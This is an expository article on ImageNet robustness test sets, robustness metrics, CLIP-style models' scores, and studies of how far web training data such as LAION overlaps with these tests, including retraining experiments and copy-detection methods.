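# Rendered, Edited and Diffusion-Generated Successors to the ImageNet Robustness Test Sets

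## ImageNet, its robustness test sets and why new ones were built

ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs that researchers use to train and compare image classifiers, which are programs that name the object in a picture. The standard version has 1,000 classes. Some are broad, such as "strawberry" or "radiator", and some are so fine that Norwich terriers and Norfolk terriers are separate classes. Classifiers are trained on more than a million photographs and tested on a separate validation set of 50,000. The usual score, top-1 accuracy, is the percentage of validation photographs for which the classifier's first choice is correct. AlexNet, the neural network that won the 2012 ImageNet competition, scores 56.5%. By 2018 the best models scored about 83%.

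ImageNet's photographs came from several searches per class on the photo-sharing site Flickr and elsewhere. Paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online market for small tasks, then kept the pictures that showed the object. Their instructions asked for photographs only, not paintings or drawings. So a good validation score is evidence of little beyond a model's accuracy on similar photographs.

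A robustness test set checks whether a classifier still names the object when the picture differs from its training photographs. Researchers call a systematic difference of this sort a distribution shift. A nuisance is a property, such as background, weather or texture, that ought not to change the label. A picture is out-of-distribution (OOD) when it is unlike the training data in some stated respect, so whether it is OOD depends on the training set. A pencil sketch of a strawberry is OOD for a model trained on ImageNet, but not for one trained on a few billion pictures from the web.

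### The six older test sets

ImageNet-C consists of corrupted copies of the ImageNet validation photographs. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, applied 15 kinds of corruption, including Gaussian noise, motion blur, snow and JPEG compression, each at five severities. The objects, poses and backgrounds stay the same.

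ImageNet-V2 was designed to differ as little as possible from the original ImageNet. For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) collected 10,000 new photographs from Flickr, uploaded in about the same period as the originals, and gave Mechanical Turk workers the original instructions. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points across a broad range of models, while sampling error would explain a drop of about one point. They attributed the drop to slightly harder pictures, and found that keeping only the easiest candidates restored the original accuracies almost exactly. The size of the drop is disputed. *The Many Faces of Robustness* (Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues, 2020) cites a re-analysis that corrects for statistical bias in how ImageNet-V2 was built and finds a drop of only 3.6%. Either way, choices about which pictures to keep can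 change a score by several points, even though nobody would normally call them a distribution shift. Some of the newer test sets make such choices on purpose.

ImageNet-R, which Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues introduced in that same paper, changes texture and style. It contains 30,000 renditions of 200 ImageNet classes, including paintings, embroideries, toys, sculptures and tattoos. The original instructions had excluded such renditions. ImageNet-Sketch covers all 1,000 classes with black-and-white drawings. *Textual Response-Aware Guidance for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness of Vision-Language Models* (2026) gives their number as 50,889.

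The last two contain ordinary photographs. ImageNet-A has 7,500 from 200 classes. Its builders chose them because ResNet-50, a widely used 50-layer network, misclassified them, and no particular factor is varied across the set. ObjectNet has about 50,000 photographs that paid workers took for the dataset, with objects in odd positions, at unusual camera angles and against varied backgrounds. Of its 313 classes, 113 overlap with ImageNet, according to the dataset notes in *Finetune Like You Pretrain* (2026).

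### Telling robustness apart from accuracy

Some corruptions are simply harder than others, so Hendrycks and Dietterich scale each one by how badly AlexNet does on it. Write $E^{f}_{s,c}$ for the error rate of model $f$ on corruption $c$ at severity $s$. The corruption error is

$$CE^{f}_{c} = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E^{f}_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{s,c}}$$

and the mean corruption error (mCE) is the average of the 15 corruption errors. Lower is better, and AlexNet scores 100% by definition. Suppose AlexNet misclassifies 50, 60, 70, 80 and 90% of the photographs at the five severities of fog, which sums to 350, while a newer model misclassifies 25, 30, 40, 50 and 65%, which sums to 210. The newer model's corruption error for fog is 210/350, or 60%.

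ResNet-50's corruption errors range from 57% of AlexNet's for brightness to 89% for frosted-glass blur, with an mCE of 76.7%. ResNet-50 also makes far fewer mistakes on undamaged photographs, with an error rate of 23.9% against AlexNet's 43.5%. When Hendrycks and Dietterich subtracted each model's clean error before taking the ratio, the apparent gain in robustness disappeared and, if anything, robustness had declined from AlexNet to ResNet. A lower mCE can therefore reflect better classification in general rather than greater robustness.

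Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, met the same confusion with unaltered photographs and proposed a cleaner way out. They took 78 models with ordinary ImageNet training and plotted each one's accuracy on the shifted set against its accuracy on ImageNet. The points fall close to a line, almost perfectly for ImageNet-V2 ($r^2 = 1.00$) and nearly as well for ObjectNet ($r^2 = 0.95$). Effective robustness is a model's height above that line:

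$$\rho(f) = \text{acc}_{\text{shifted}}(f) - \beta(\text{acc}_{\text{ImageNet}}(f))$$

Here $\beta(x)$ is the accuracy on the shifted set that the line predicts for a model with ImageNet accuracy $x$.

Two imaginary models from their paper make the point. Model A scores 80% on ImageNet and 75% on the shifted set; model B scores 90% and 76%. B has the higher shifted accuracy. For ImageNet-V2, Recht and colleagues had fitted the line as new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2, which predicts 68.6% for A and 79.7% for B. A therefore has an effective robustness of +6.4 points and B of −3.7. (Taori and colleagues fitted theirs on rescaled axes, which stretch differences near 0 and 100%, so their own values would come out a little differently.)

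Few models stood above the line in 2020. Most of those that did had seen much more training data, and the gain was small, at 2.1 points for a ResNet-152 trained on 11,000 ImageNet classes. More data did not always help, and a ResNet-101 trained on 300 million images from a Google collection came out at −0.23. The measure also depends on models' scores following a line. On ImageNet-A the line bends sharply, because the pictures were chosen for ResNet-50's mistakes. Models weaker than ResNet-50 score near chance on them, while the scores of stronger models rise steeply, so Taori and colleagues had to fit the two parts separately.

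### CLIP, and what current models score

AlexNet and ResNet-50 learn their 1,000 classes from labelled examples. CLIP, which OpenAI introduced in 2021, learns from captioned images from the web, and its name now also refers to a family of models. It has two networks, one that turns an image into a vector and one that turns a text into a vector of the same length. Training moves the vectors of an image and its caption closer together and those of mismatched pairs further apart (*Generative Models*, 2026).

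Such a model can classify without any training on the task. The user writes each class name into a template, "A photo of a {object}", and runs the results through the text network, which for ImageNet gives 1,000 vectors $t_y$. The image network turns the picture into a vector $v$. With all vectors scaled to length one, the probability of class $y$, in the form given by *Scaling Full Conformal Image Classifiers* (2026), is

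$$p_y = \frac{\exp(v \cdot t_y / \tau)}{\sum_j \exp(v \cdot t_j / \tau)}$$

where $\tau$ is a small constant that sharpens the differences. If a picture has a similarity of 0.30 with "strawberry" and 0.25 with "radiator", and $\tau$ is 0.01, strawberry comes out about 148 times as probable. The field calls this zero-shot classification. The name refers to the lack of training on the task; it carries no promise that the model has never met such pictures. Testers may also give the model a hint. In *Finetune Like You Pretrain* the template for ImageNet-Sketch is "This is a sketch of a", so the text half of the model has the shift spelled out for it.

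The other common protocol is the linear probe, in which researchers freeze the image network and train a single linear layer on ImageNet's labelled photographs to predict the class from the network's output vectors. This works for models without a text encoder, such as Meta's DINOv3, which learns from images alone.

The table gives top-1 accuracy (%) for leading models. The April 2025 rows come from *Perception Encoder* (Bolya, Huang and colleagues, 2025), which introduced Meta's PE models. The August 2025 rows come from *DINOv3* (2025), and the September 2026 rows come from *IronViT* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2026), which did not test on ObjectNet. SigLIP 2 is Google's counterpart to CLIP.

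| Model | Protocol | Date | ImageNet | R | Sketch | A | ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PE-core G | zero-shot | April 2025 | 85.4 | 96.5 | 76.5 | 92.6 | 88.2 |
| SigLIP 2 g-opt | zero-shot | April 2025 | 85.0 | 96.6 | 77.4 | 90.5 | 88.0 |
| PE-core G | linear probe | August 2025 | 89.3 | 92.2 | 71.9 | 89.0 | 80.2 |
| DINOv3 7B | linear probe | August 2025 | 88.4 | 91.1 | 71.3 | 86.9 | 79.0 |
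| PE-core L | zero-shot | September 2026 | 83.6 | 95.3 | 73.5 | 90.2 | – |
| SigLIP 2 So400M | zero-shot | September 2026 | 83.8 | 95.8 | 76.0 | 85.6 | – |
| IronViT-Softmax | zero-shot | September 2026 | 83.3 | 94.1 | 71.2 | 82.0 | – |

ResNet-50 classified 36.1% of ImageNet-R correctly in 2020, and the best models now have less than four percentage points left to gain on it. ImageNet-Sketch has the most room for improvement, partly because it keeps all 1,000 ImageNet classes, including the terrier breeds.

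Scores in different columns are not directly comparable. PE-core G does better on ImageNet-R than on ImageNet itself, probably because ImageNet-R has only a fifth as many classes. Counting only those 200 classes reduces ResNet-50's error on ordinary ImageNet photographs from 23.9% to 7.9%. Zero-shot and linear-probe scores are not comparable either. PE-core G scores 88.2% on ObjectNet zero-shot and 80.2% with a linear probe, a much larger gap than the one between rival models under either protocol.

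Progress on these sets has been slow since spring 2025. Huang and colleagues found that PE-core and SigLIP 2 still beat the group's own newer model on average. PE-core G, the largest they tested, averaged 86.2% over ImageNet-V2, R, A and Sketch. Older CLIP models remain far behind. In November 2026, *Text Is Just Another Shot in Vision-Language Models* reported an average of 82.8% over four shifted sets for a small classifier trained on top of PE-core L with 16 labelled pictures per class, while the best method reported for CLIP reached 61.6%.

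The new models also seem to have effective robustness on ImageNet-V2. PE-core G scores 80.2%, which is 5.6 points above the 74.6% that Recht and colleagues' line predicts. But the line describes models trained on ImageNet. For a model trained on web data, ImageNet-V2 may be a different shift or hardly a shift at all.

### Three reasons for building new sets

One complaint about the older sets was that their corruptions were unrealistic. ImageNet-C ignores the depth of a scene. Its fog, for instance, is a random cloud texture applied without regard to distance, but real fog hides distant things more than close ones. In *3D Common Corruptions and Data Augmentation*, Kar, Yeo and colleagues (2022) made the same objection to ImageNet-C's motion blur, which smears everything alike, whereas a moving camera smears nearby objects more than the background. They instead worked out the depth of the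 scene first and corrupted the picture accordingly, and applying this method to ImageNet produced ImageNet-3DCC. Their case for the new set rested on realism, and they did not argue that models had outgrown the older benchmarks.

It is less clear how much the lack of realism matters. Taori and colleagues compared 204 models and found that robustness to artificial shifts predicted robustness to natural ones weakly at best. Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues disagreed. They collected 1,000 naturally blurry photographs and found that results on artificial blur tracked results on these photographs. Training on artificially distorted pictures also cut ResNet-50's error on ImageNet-R from 63.9% to 53.2%, but the same kind of training did little to improve results on photographs of shopfronts from a new country. It seems safest to check separately whether each artificial shift stands in for a real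 one.

A second reason for building new sets was to control what varies between images. Photographs from the web vary in many ways at once. If a classifier fails on a bronze sculpture of a dog, the cause may be the material, the colour, the pose or the museum background, and ImageNet-R provides no way to tell which. Hendrycks and colleagues blamed this lack of control for the field's inability to settle its disputes, because existing sets changed time, camera and location together, in unspecified ways. They could separate these factors for the shopfronts because Google's Street View records where, when and with which camera it took each picture. Changing only the country roughly doubled error rates, while changing only the year or the camera had much less effect. Such records are rare, and arranging objects by hand is slow; ObjectNet took 5,982 workers. A rendering engine can turn a chair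 by ten degrees without changing anything else. Image editing and text-guided generation could do something similar for backgrounds and textures, though less exactly.

The third reason is the rise in scores shown above. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) argue in *LAION-C* that web collections already contain the noise, blur and compression used in ImageNet-C, so a high score from a model trained on them may now reflect familiarity rather than generalisation. The test set is named after LAION, a family of public collections of hundreds of millions to billions of captioned web images, on which many CLIP-type models were trained.

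Familiarity cannot explain all of the rise. Bolya and colleagues kept the same 2.3 billion captioned training pictures and changed only the training recipe. A final stage at higher resolution added 0.5 points on ImageNet and 1.4 on the average of six test sets, most of them shifted. Heavier cropping and colour changes during training added 2.4 points on ObjectNet. These gains cannot have come from adding test-like pictures, although a better recipe might also have helped the model learn more from those already in the data.

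### How diffusion models make and alter pictures

Several of the newer sets rely on diffusion models, generators that learn to remove noise. During training, the program takes a picture $x_0$ and blends it with random noise $\varepsilon$:

$$x_t = \sqrt{a_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-a_t}\,\varepsilon$$

The number $a_t$ falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as the step $t$ rises. At $a_t = 0.25$, for example, the blend contains the picture scaled by 0.5 and the noise scaled by about 0.87. The network has to predict the noise from the blend, the step number and the picture's caption.

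To generate an image, the program starts from pure noise. At each step, a network predicts the noise in the image and the program removes a little of it, typically for dozens of steps, until a picture remains. To make the picture match the caption more closely, the program usually makes two predictions at every step, one with the caption and one without, and exaggerates the difference between them. Stable Diffusion, the best-known open model of this kind, does this on a compressed version of the image and decodes the result at the end. *ImageNet-D* (Zhang, Pan and colleagues, 2024) used it with prompts such as "A backpack in the wheat field".

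A diffusion model can also edit an existing photograph. It adds noise to the photograph up to some intermediate step, then removes the noise guided by a new text prompt. A little noise preserves the outlines and layout and changes mostly texture, while a lot of noise lets the prompt change more of the image, and the object itself may turn into something else.

This creates a problem that ImageNet-C did not have, since a blurred photograph of a backpack still shows a backpack. A generated picture's label comes from the prompt, but the generator may have drawn a different object or none. Pictures that don't show the labeled object are called out-of-class images. If they stay in a test set, a classifier's correct answers on them are counted as errors. Zhang and colleagues therefore had people check their pictures.

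For comparing whole sets of pictures the common measure is the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID). It passes both sets through a neural network, originally one called Inception, and records the mean $\mu$ and the covariance $\Sigma$ of the resulting features, that is, their average values and how they vary together:

$$\text{FID} = \lVert \mu_1 - \mu_2 \rVert^2 + \text{Tr}\left(\Sigma_1 + \Sigma_2 - 2(\Sigma_1 \Sigma_2)^{1/2}\right)$$

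With a single feature, this reduces to the squared difference of the means plus the squared difference of the standard deviations. Two sets with means 0 and 3 and standard deviations 1 and 2 are at a distance of 9 + 1 = 10. A lower value means the sets are more alike. The value depends on the network used, so values from different networks can't be compared. Li and colleagues, for example, used a CLIP image encoder. FID also ignores labels, so a set full of out-of-class images can score well. A high value can come from the shift the builders intended or from generator artifacts, the traces that rendering, editing or generation leaves in a picture.

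## How much the older test sets overlap with web training data

Web training data can overlap with a test set in two ways. In sample contamination, the training data contains copies or near-duplicates of test images. A near-duplicate is the same picture apart from small shifts, crops or recompression. In domain contamination, the training data contains many other pictures of the same kind, such as sketches of other dogs by other people, even if it contains no copies. Researchers in Tübingen ran a retraining experiment on each, in 2023 and 2024, and the results seem to conflict at first. In the first experiment, CLIP kept most of its accuracy on sketches when retrained without the images that most resembled the test sketches. In the second, its accuracy on drawings and paintings fell by almost half when it was trained only on photographs.

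### Copies of the test images in LAION

Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023), in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, measured how closely LAION-400M, the LAION collection of about 400 million images, matches the ImageNet validation set and five of the robustness sets (all but ImageNet-C). They passed every picture through the image network of a CLIP model and compared the resulting vectors by cosine similarity:

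$$s(a,b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert a \rVert \, \lVert b \rVert}$$

The value is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. For a test image $t$ and a training set $D$, the nearest-neighbour similarity is the highest value that any training image reaches:

$$s_D(t) = \max_{x \in D} s(t,x)$$

Images with a high similarity tend to share subject and style. The group counted a test image as having a near-duplicate if some training image lay within a distance of 0.05, or a similarity of about 0.95 or more.

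| Test set | Images | Near-duplicates in ImageNet training set | Near-duplicates in LAION-400M | Nearest neighbour is in LAION-400M, not ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet validation | 50,000 | 1,336 (2.67%) | 70 (0.14%) | 16.8% |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 50,889 | 18 (0.04%) | 1,553 (3.1%) | 97.9% |
| ImageNet-R | 30,000 | 104 (0.35%) | 297 (0.99%) | 87.9% |
| ImageNet-A | 7,500 | 10 (0.13%) | 5 (0.07%) | 47.4% |
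| ImageNet-V2 | 10,000 | 10 (0.10%) | 24 (0.24%) | 39.0% |
| ObjectNet (shared classes) | 18,574 | 0 | 0 | 63.2% |

The closest match for almost every sketch is in LAION, while the closest match for most validation photographs is in ImageNet, even though LAION has some 300 times as many pictures. So the sketch set, which counts as a distant shift for a model trained on ImageNet, has more copies in a LAION model's training data than any other test set. ObjectNet's photographs were taken specially for it, and none has a near-duplicate in either collection.

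Other audits report overlaps of a few per cent. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), OpenAI's original CLIP paper, gives a median overlap of 2.2% and an average of 3.2% across its test datasets. The highest figure was 21.5%, for Country211, which tests whether a model can recognise the country where a photograph was taken. *Data Leakage in Visual Datasets* (Ramos, Ramos and Garcia, 2025) reports that the team behind OpenCLIP, the open-source version of CLIP, estimated that 1% to 5% of their test images were in LAION-400M. The team used perceptual hashes, short fingerprints that change little when an image is resized or recompressed.

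Ramos and colleagues also ran their own search with CLIP vectors, calling two pictures identical at a similarity of 0.98 or more and near-identical between 0.95 and 0.98. By this measure, 4.64% of ImageNet's 100,000 test images (a separate split from the validation set) have a match in LAION. An OpenCLIP model trained on LAION scored 67.65% on the 2,281 validation images with near-identical matches, against 54.18% on the whole validation set. Leaving those images out lowers the overall score by only 0.64 points, to 53.54%. Memorization may not fully explain the higher score on the matched images, since pictures that circulate widely on the web may simply be typical and easy. The group's control, a random sample of equal size, cannot rule this out.

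The two searches gave very different counts for the validation set. One found matches in LAION for 70 of its images and the other for 2,281, both with a similarity cut-off of 0.95. They used different CLIP image networks, so a similarity of 0.95 need not mean the same thing in both, and a duplicate rate is hard to interpret without knowing the network and cut-off used. Ramos and colleagues also note that their near-identical pairs often show the same person or object in a different pose, which many people would not call a copy.

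CLIP vectors also miss many altered copies. When Ramos and colleagues cropped, rotated, recoloured or otherwise changed photographs, the 0.95 cut-off caught 16% of them. *DataComp* (2023), a project for comparing ways of building training sets, reports that CLIP found 2% of the copies in a collection of edited images when the cut-off was set so that nine in ten flagged pairs were real matches. The counts in the table are therefore probably too low, at least for edited pictures.

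A model may also have trained on a test image without learning its correct label. Ramos and colleagues found 789 ImageNet validation images with an identical twin in the training set, and 778 of the twins carry a different label. ResNet-50 scores 100% on the 11 images with matching labels but 29.18% on the other 778, far below its usual 80.37%, evidently because it memorised the training labels and repeats them. Mayilvahanan and colleagues found that a CLIP model trained on LAION correctly classified 35% of the sketches with nothing similar in LAION (a nearest-neighbour similarity of 0.38), and only about 69% of those with a copy there. The score on copied sketches may not be higher because CLIP learns from captions instead of labels, and a web caption may not mention the object at all.

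### Retraining without the closest matches

That rise from 35% to 69% is a correlation, and the close matches may not be its cause, since common objects drawn in a common way have close matches on the web and are probably easier to recognise anyway. To measure the effect of the close matches, Mayilvahanan and colleagues removed them from the training data and retrained CLIP from scratch.

They began with LAION-200M, a version of LAION-400M without its internal duplicates, on which CLIP performs almost as well as on the full collection. To this they added ImageNet's training photographs with captions of the form "a photo of a" plus the class name, so that the large training set contained the small one. The aim was to make the large set no closer to the test images than ImageNet is. They call the full list of nearest-neighbour similarities between a training set and a test set $T$ the similarity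 gap:

$$S(D,T) = \{\, s_D(t) : t \in T \,\}$$

The pruning rule brings the gap of the large set into line with ImageNet's:

1. For each test image $t$, find the most similar ImageNet training image and record its similarity, $s_{\text{IN}}(t)$.
2. Delete every image $x$ in the large set for which $s(t,x) > s_{\text{IN}}(t)$.
3. Do this for all test images, then train a new model on what is left.

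If a test sketch of a strawberry has a similarity of 0.62 to its nearest ImageNet photograph, and three strawberry drawings in LAION have similarities of 0.97, 0.71 and 0.60 to the sketch, the rule deletes the first two drawings and keeps the third. This is much stricter than removing near-duplicates: 1,553 test sketches had near-duplicates in LAION, but pruning for ImageNet-Sketch removed 8.3 million training images. The rule would also have removed most edited copies that a near-duplicate cut-off of 0.95 would have missed.

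The table shows top-1 accuracy (%) for the small CLIP model (ViT-B/32) that the group trained on each version.

| Training data | Images removed | ImageNet | V2 | Sketch | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-200M + ImageNet | – | 68.66 | 59.7 | 50.21 | 72.9 |
| pruned for ImageNet validation | 0.4 million | 68.62 | 59.47 | 49.58 | 72.74 |
| pruned for ImageNet-Sketch | 8.3 million | 68.34 | 59.52 | 44.78 | 69.35 |
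| pruned for ImageNet-R | 5.7 million | 68.71 | 59.6 | 46.92 | 69.48 |
| pruned for all six sets | 12.4 million | 68.05 | 58.61 | 44.12 | 67.88 |

Accuracy fell by 5.4 points on ImageNet-Sketch and 3.4 points on ImageNet-R. These losses are small compared with CLIP's advantage over ImageNet models. Based on the line used to measure effective robustness, a model with ordinary ImageNet training and 68.34% accuracy on the validation set would score roughly 14% on ImageNet-Sketch. The pruned CLIP model scored 44.78%, about 31 points higher. Mayilvahanan and colleagues concluded that close matches explain only a little of CLIP's performance, and that CLIP learned more general features because its training data was large and diverse.

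Two details in the table suggest that removing near-duplicates explains only part of the drop in scores. Only 3.1% of the test sketches have near-duplicates in the training data, so getting all of those wrong would lower the score by at most 3.1 points. At least part of the 5.4-point drop must therefore come from removing images that merely resembled the test sketches. Pruning for ImageNet-Sketch also lowered the ImageNet-R score as much as pruning for ImageNet-R did. The two sets overlap in style, and training on fewer drawings in general apparently hurts the model.

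A cruder version of the experiment gave a similar result. The group deleted 50, 100 or 150 million images from LAION-200M, starting with those most similar to a test set, and accuracy on that set fell much faster than when they deleted images at random. When they started with the least similar images, they could delete about half the collection with almost no loss of accuracy. Their best selection of 100 million images gave an average accuracy of 50.7% over the six sets, against 51.1% for the whole of LAION-400M. The most similar images matter because they resemble ImageNet's test sets, not because they are the best pictures in LAION for any task. When the group checked this on two sets of digits, one handwritten and one from house numbers, the pattern often reversed.

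### Retraining without drawings and paintings

Pruning by similarity removes a sketch of a dog from the training data only if the test set contains a sketch like it, so other sketches remain. The 2023 paper acknowledges this and does not claim to have measured how CLIP would do on a kind of picture it had never seen. That would take a classifier able to recognise every sketch in LAION, and the paper expresses doubt that anyone could cleanly define what counts as a sketch. It is unclear, for example, whether a tattoo or a small drawing on a mug would qualify.

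*In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) classifies images by texture. An image that keeps the fine texture of the real thing is natural, even if it is grainy or has a watermark. An image with flat or simplified texture, such as a sketch, painting or graphic, is a rendition. Anything in between is ambiguous, including a tattoo on a clearly visible arm. One author labelled 19,000 random LAION images and 12,000 from existing test sets. Two more later relabelled 3,000 of the LAION images, and the majority label matched the original 93% of the time.

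They trained domain classifiers on 13,000 of these labelled images to sort pictures by kind, such as natural image or rendition, regardless of the object shown. They set the thresholds for 98% precision on the validation images, so 98% of the pictures accepted as natural were natural, and likewise for renditions. At these thresholds, the classifiers accepted only 41% of the natural images and 35% of the renditions in the validation sample, and left the rest unsorted. LAION-200M is large enough that they still obtained 57 million natural images, which form LAION-Natural, and 16 million renditions, which form LAION-Rendition.

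The group then trained CLIP from scratch on LAION-Natural and on a random subset of LAION-200M of the same size. They also built mixtures in which renditions replaced 13 or 16 million of the natural images. They tested on the ImageNet sets and on DomainNet, which covers 345 classes in photographs, paintings, clip art, sketches, quick doodles and infographics. The natural column below averages five test sets, including ImageNet validation, V2, A and ObjectNet. The rendition column averages seven, including ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-R. All figures are top-1 accuracy (%).

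| Training data (57 million images) | Natural | Renditions | Natural, cleaned | Renditions, cleaned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-Natural | 36.88 | 21.98 | 39.72 | 17.81 |
| with 13 million renditions swapped in | 37.28 | 40.48 | 38.97 | 40.78 |
| with 16 million renditions swapped in | 36.92 | 41.46 | 38.58 | 42.07 |
| random subset of LAION-200M | 37.62 | 40.66 | 36.99 | 39.58 |

A model trained on photographs, without renditions, scored 21.98% on renditions, against 40.66% for a model trained on the random subset. The gap widened after the group removed images of the wrong kind from the test sets, with scores of 17.81% and 39.58%. Of 1,000 ImageNet-R images that the group labelled, 22 were natural and 119 ambiguous, and in ImageNet-Sketch 49 of 1,000 were natural. Such images had inflated the accuracy of the model trained on photographs.

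Accuracy on the natural test sets hardly changed, and LAION-Natural scored higher on the cleaned versions. This suggests that filtering did not remove whole classes of objects or leave only poor pictures, since either should have lowered accuracy on photographs too. The mixtures support this, because swapping in renditions while keeping the dataset the same size recovered nearly all the lost accuracy.

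CLIP learns something about drawings from photographs. An accuracy of 17.81% over hundreds of classes is far above chance, and the more natural images a training set held, the fewer renditions the group had to add to reach a given accuracy. But renditions raised accuracy far more per image. The random subset contained perhaps 4.5 to 8 million of them, by the group's estimates for LAION-200M, enough to almost double the score.

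### Why both results hold

The 2024 group ran its domain classifiers over the pruned training sets from 2023. At the strict threshold, LAION-200M contains 15.7 million renditions. Pruning for ImageNet-R had removed 2.4 million of them, leaving 13.3 million. The version pruned for all six test sets was still at least 6.4% renditions, or about 12 million images. By the same measure, ImageNet's training set is 0.4% renditions, or about 5,000 images.

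So the two training sets that the first experiment treated as equally distant from the test images held very different numbers of drawings. The pruning rule uses only the closest match for each test image. The strawberry sketch's closest ImageNet neighbour has a similarity of 0.62. After pruning, LAION has nothing above 0.62 for that sketch, but it may have a thousand drawings at 0.60, where ImageNet has one or two photographs. For ImageNet-Sketch, the 2023 paper reports that about 8.9 million images in the pruned set had a similarity within 10% of the cut-off, against 131,000 in ImageNet's training set.

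The 2023 measurements and the narrow conclusion that copies and very close matches account for little of CLIP's accuracy on sketches therefore still hold. The broader conclusion that scale and diversity taught CLIP to handle unfamiliar kinds of picture does not hold, because its training data already included sketches. Mayilvahanan and colleagues also compared effective robustness. On ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch, models trained on LAION-Natural were much closer to the trend line for ImageNet-trained models than models trained on the mixed data were.

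OpenAI anticipated this possibility in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, which describes CLIP as getting round the problem of generalisation by training on a dataset so large and varied that, it is hoped, all data will be effectively familiar. The paper calls that assumption naive and gives handwritten digits as a counterexample. The assumption mostly held for sketches and paintings, which helps anyone who wants a model that recognises sketches but makes ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch poor tests of how a web-trained model handles a style it has not seen. PE-core G's 96.5% on ImageNet-R probably measures accuracy on a familiar kind of picture.

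The case is less clear for the sets of ordinary photographs. On ImageNet-V2, ImageNet-A and ObjectNet, models trained on any of the LAION subsets had similar effective robustness, with or without renditions. Pruning for ObjectNet in 2023 also changed the ObjectNet score by only 0.3 points. These results rule out renditions and very close matches as the source of CLIP's advantage there, but domain contamination remains possible because neither experiment removed photographs taken from odd angles or against odd backgrounds. LAION-Natural is full of photographs, and some of them must show chairs lying on their sides. The experiments also don't settle the question for ImageNet-C. Blurry and grainy photographs counted as natural as long as their texture survived, so LAION-Natural probably contains many of the corruptions that Li and colleagues suspect web-trained models of having learned.

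### Weak points in the evidence

Both experiments use CLIP models to sort images for a test of CLIP itself. The 2023 experiment used a CLIP network to decide which images were similar, and both domain classifiers in the 2024 experiment started from a CLIP model trained on two billion LAION images. If CLIP's vectors miss a similarity between pictures that still helps in training, pruning will have left those pictures in. The 2023 experiment repeated its similarity measurements for ImageNet's training set with a larger CLIP model and found rank correlations of 0.80 to 0.93 between the two models, lowest for ObjectNet. This suggests that the choice of CLIP model matters little, though both models could miss the same similarities. A network trained without captions would have been a harder test. The 2024 result is less sensitive to such errors, because misclassifying a few pictures is unlikely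 to produce a difference of nearly 19 points. Any renditions left in LAION-Natural would also have helped the model trained on it, making the measured difference too small.

A more serious gap is that LAION-Natural leaves out all the ambiguous images, which make up 64% of LAION-200M at the strict threshold. Some contain a drawing next to a real object, which may be what lets a model connect the two. The random subset included such images, so they may contribute to its advantage over LAION-Natural, along with the clear renditions. The group also did not check whether natural images and renditions cover the same objects equally often.

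All the retrained models were small (ViT-B/32), and the photograph-only training set had 57 million images, about a fortieth of the 2.3 billion used for PE-core. Mayilvahanan and colleagues trained on subsets of 4 to 57 million images and found that, across this range, the photograph-only models reached a steady fraction of the usual accuracy, about 0.4 on most of the cleaned rendition sets. They expect this to continue at larger scales. That is a reasonable guess, but the range covers little more than a factor of ten, and a large model trained on billions of photographs might lag less.

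The 2024 experiment covers one pair of domains. The paper says the same should hold for others, provided someone can label the boundary. Texture separates photographs from drawings fairly clearly, but no one has an equally clear criterion for ImageNet-A, whose pictures have little in common except that a ResNet-50 misclassified them.

### Finding and removing test images

Methods for dealing with sample contamination have improved since these audits. Much of the recent work concerns vision-language models that answer questions about pictures or match them with long captions, but the search for copied images is the same.

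Overlap checks have changed mainly by moving from CLIP vectors to copy detectors, which are networks trained to recognise a picture after cropping, recolouring or overlays. *DataComp* used one to delete evaluation images from its pool of web data before anyone trained on it. A CLIP-based filter had to remove over twice as much data as the copy detector to find most of the copies.

Matches flagged by a copy detector still need checking. *Aligning Forest and Trees in Images & Long Captions for Visually Grounded Understanding* (2026) describes an audit of three common web-sourced training sets in which a copy detector flagged 1,195 candidate pairs. Manual inspection confirmed real overlap for 15 of the 25,417 test images (0.06%), and removing them changed average scores by at most 0.02 points. *ViCLIP-OT* (2026), which introduces a Vietnamese image-text model, reports far more overlap in one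 benchmark, where a copy detector matched 401 of the 558 test images (71.9%) to the training data. Because Vietnamese training data is scarce, the duplicates were deleted from the test set, which left 157 images. A second benchmark had no duplicates. Overlap depends heavily on where the training and test images came from, so an average rate is a poor guide to any particular test set.

Choosing the cut-off is still difficult. *Measuring Pretraining Contamination in Public Medical Vision-Language Benchmarks* (2026) derives it from the training data. The paper takes 5,000 of the 1.85 million training images, finds the nearest neighbour of each among the others, and sets the cut-off so that only the closest 1% of those pairs pass. It stresses that even this identifies unusually close neighbours, not proven copies, because scans of two patients from the same angle can look nearly identical. Black-and-white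 sketches of a single object on a white page may well pose the same problem.

*20/20 Vision Language Models* (2026), from the data-curation company DatologyAI, adds the text. The same picture often appears in several datasets with different questions, and the company regards these as legitimate training material. Its program deletes a training item only if the image similarity to a test item is at least 0.95 and the text also matches. For the text it splits the test question and answer into runs of four consecutive words, $N(\text{test})$, and calculates what share of them occurs in the training text:

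$$C = \frac{|N(\text{test}) \cap N(\text{train})|}{|N(\text{test})|}$$

The default cut-off is 0.8. A question and answer of twelve words contain nine such runs, so if eight of them recur in the training text, $C$ is 0.89 and the program removes the item. Over 62 benchmarks, this removed 0.19% of the training data. Where a benchmark has no usable text, the program uses the image alone and requires a similarity of at least 0.995. This rule would presumably apply to image classification sets, since they have only class names. The image comparison also has a weakness, because it uses DINOv2, a network trained on images alone, which Ramos and colleagues had found poor at recognising cropped and rotated copies.

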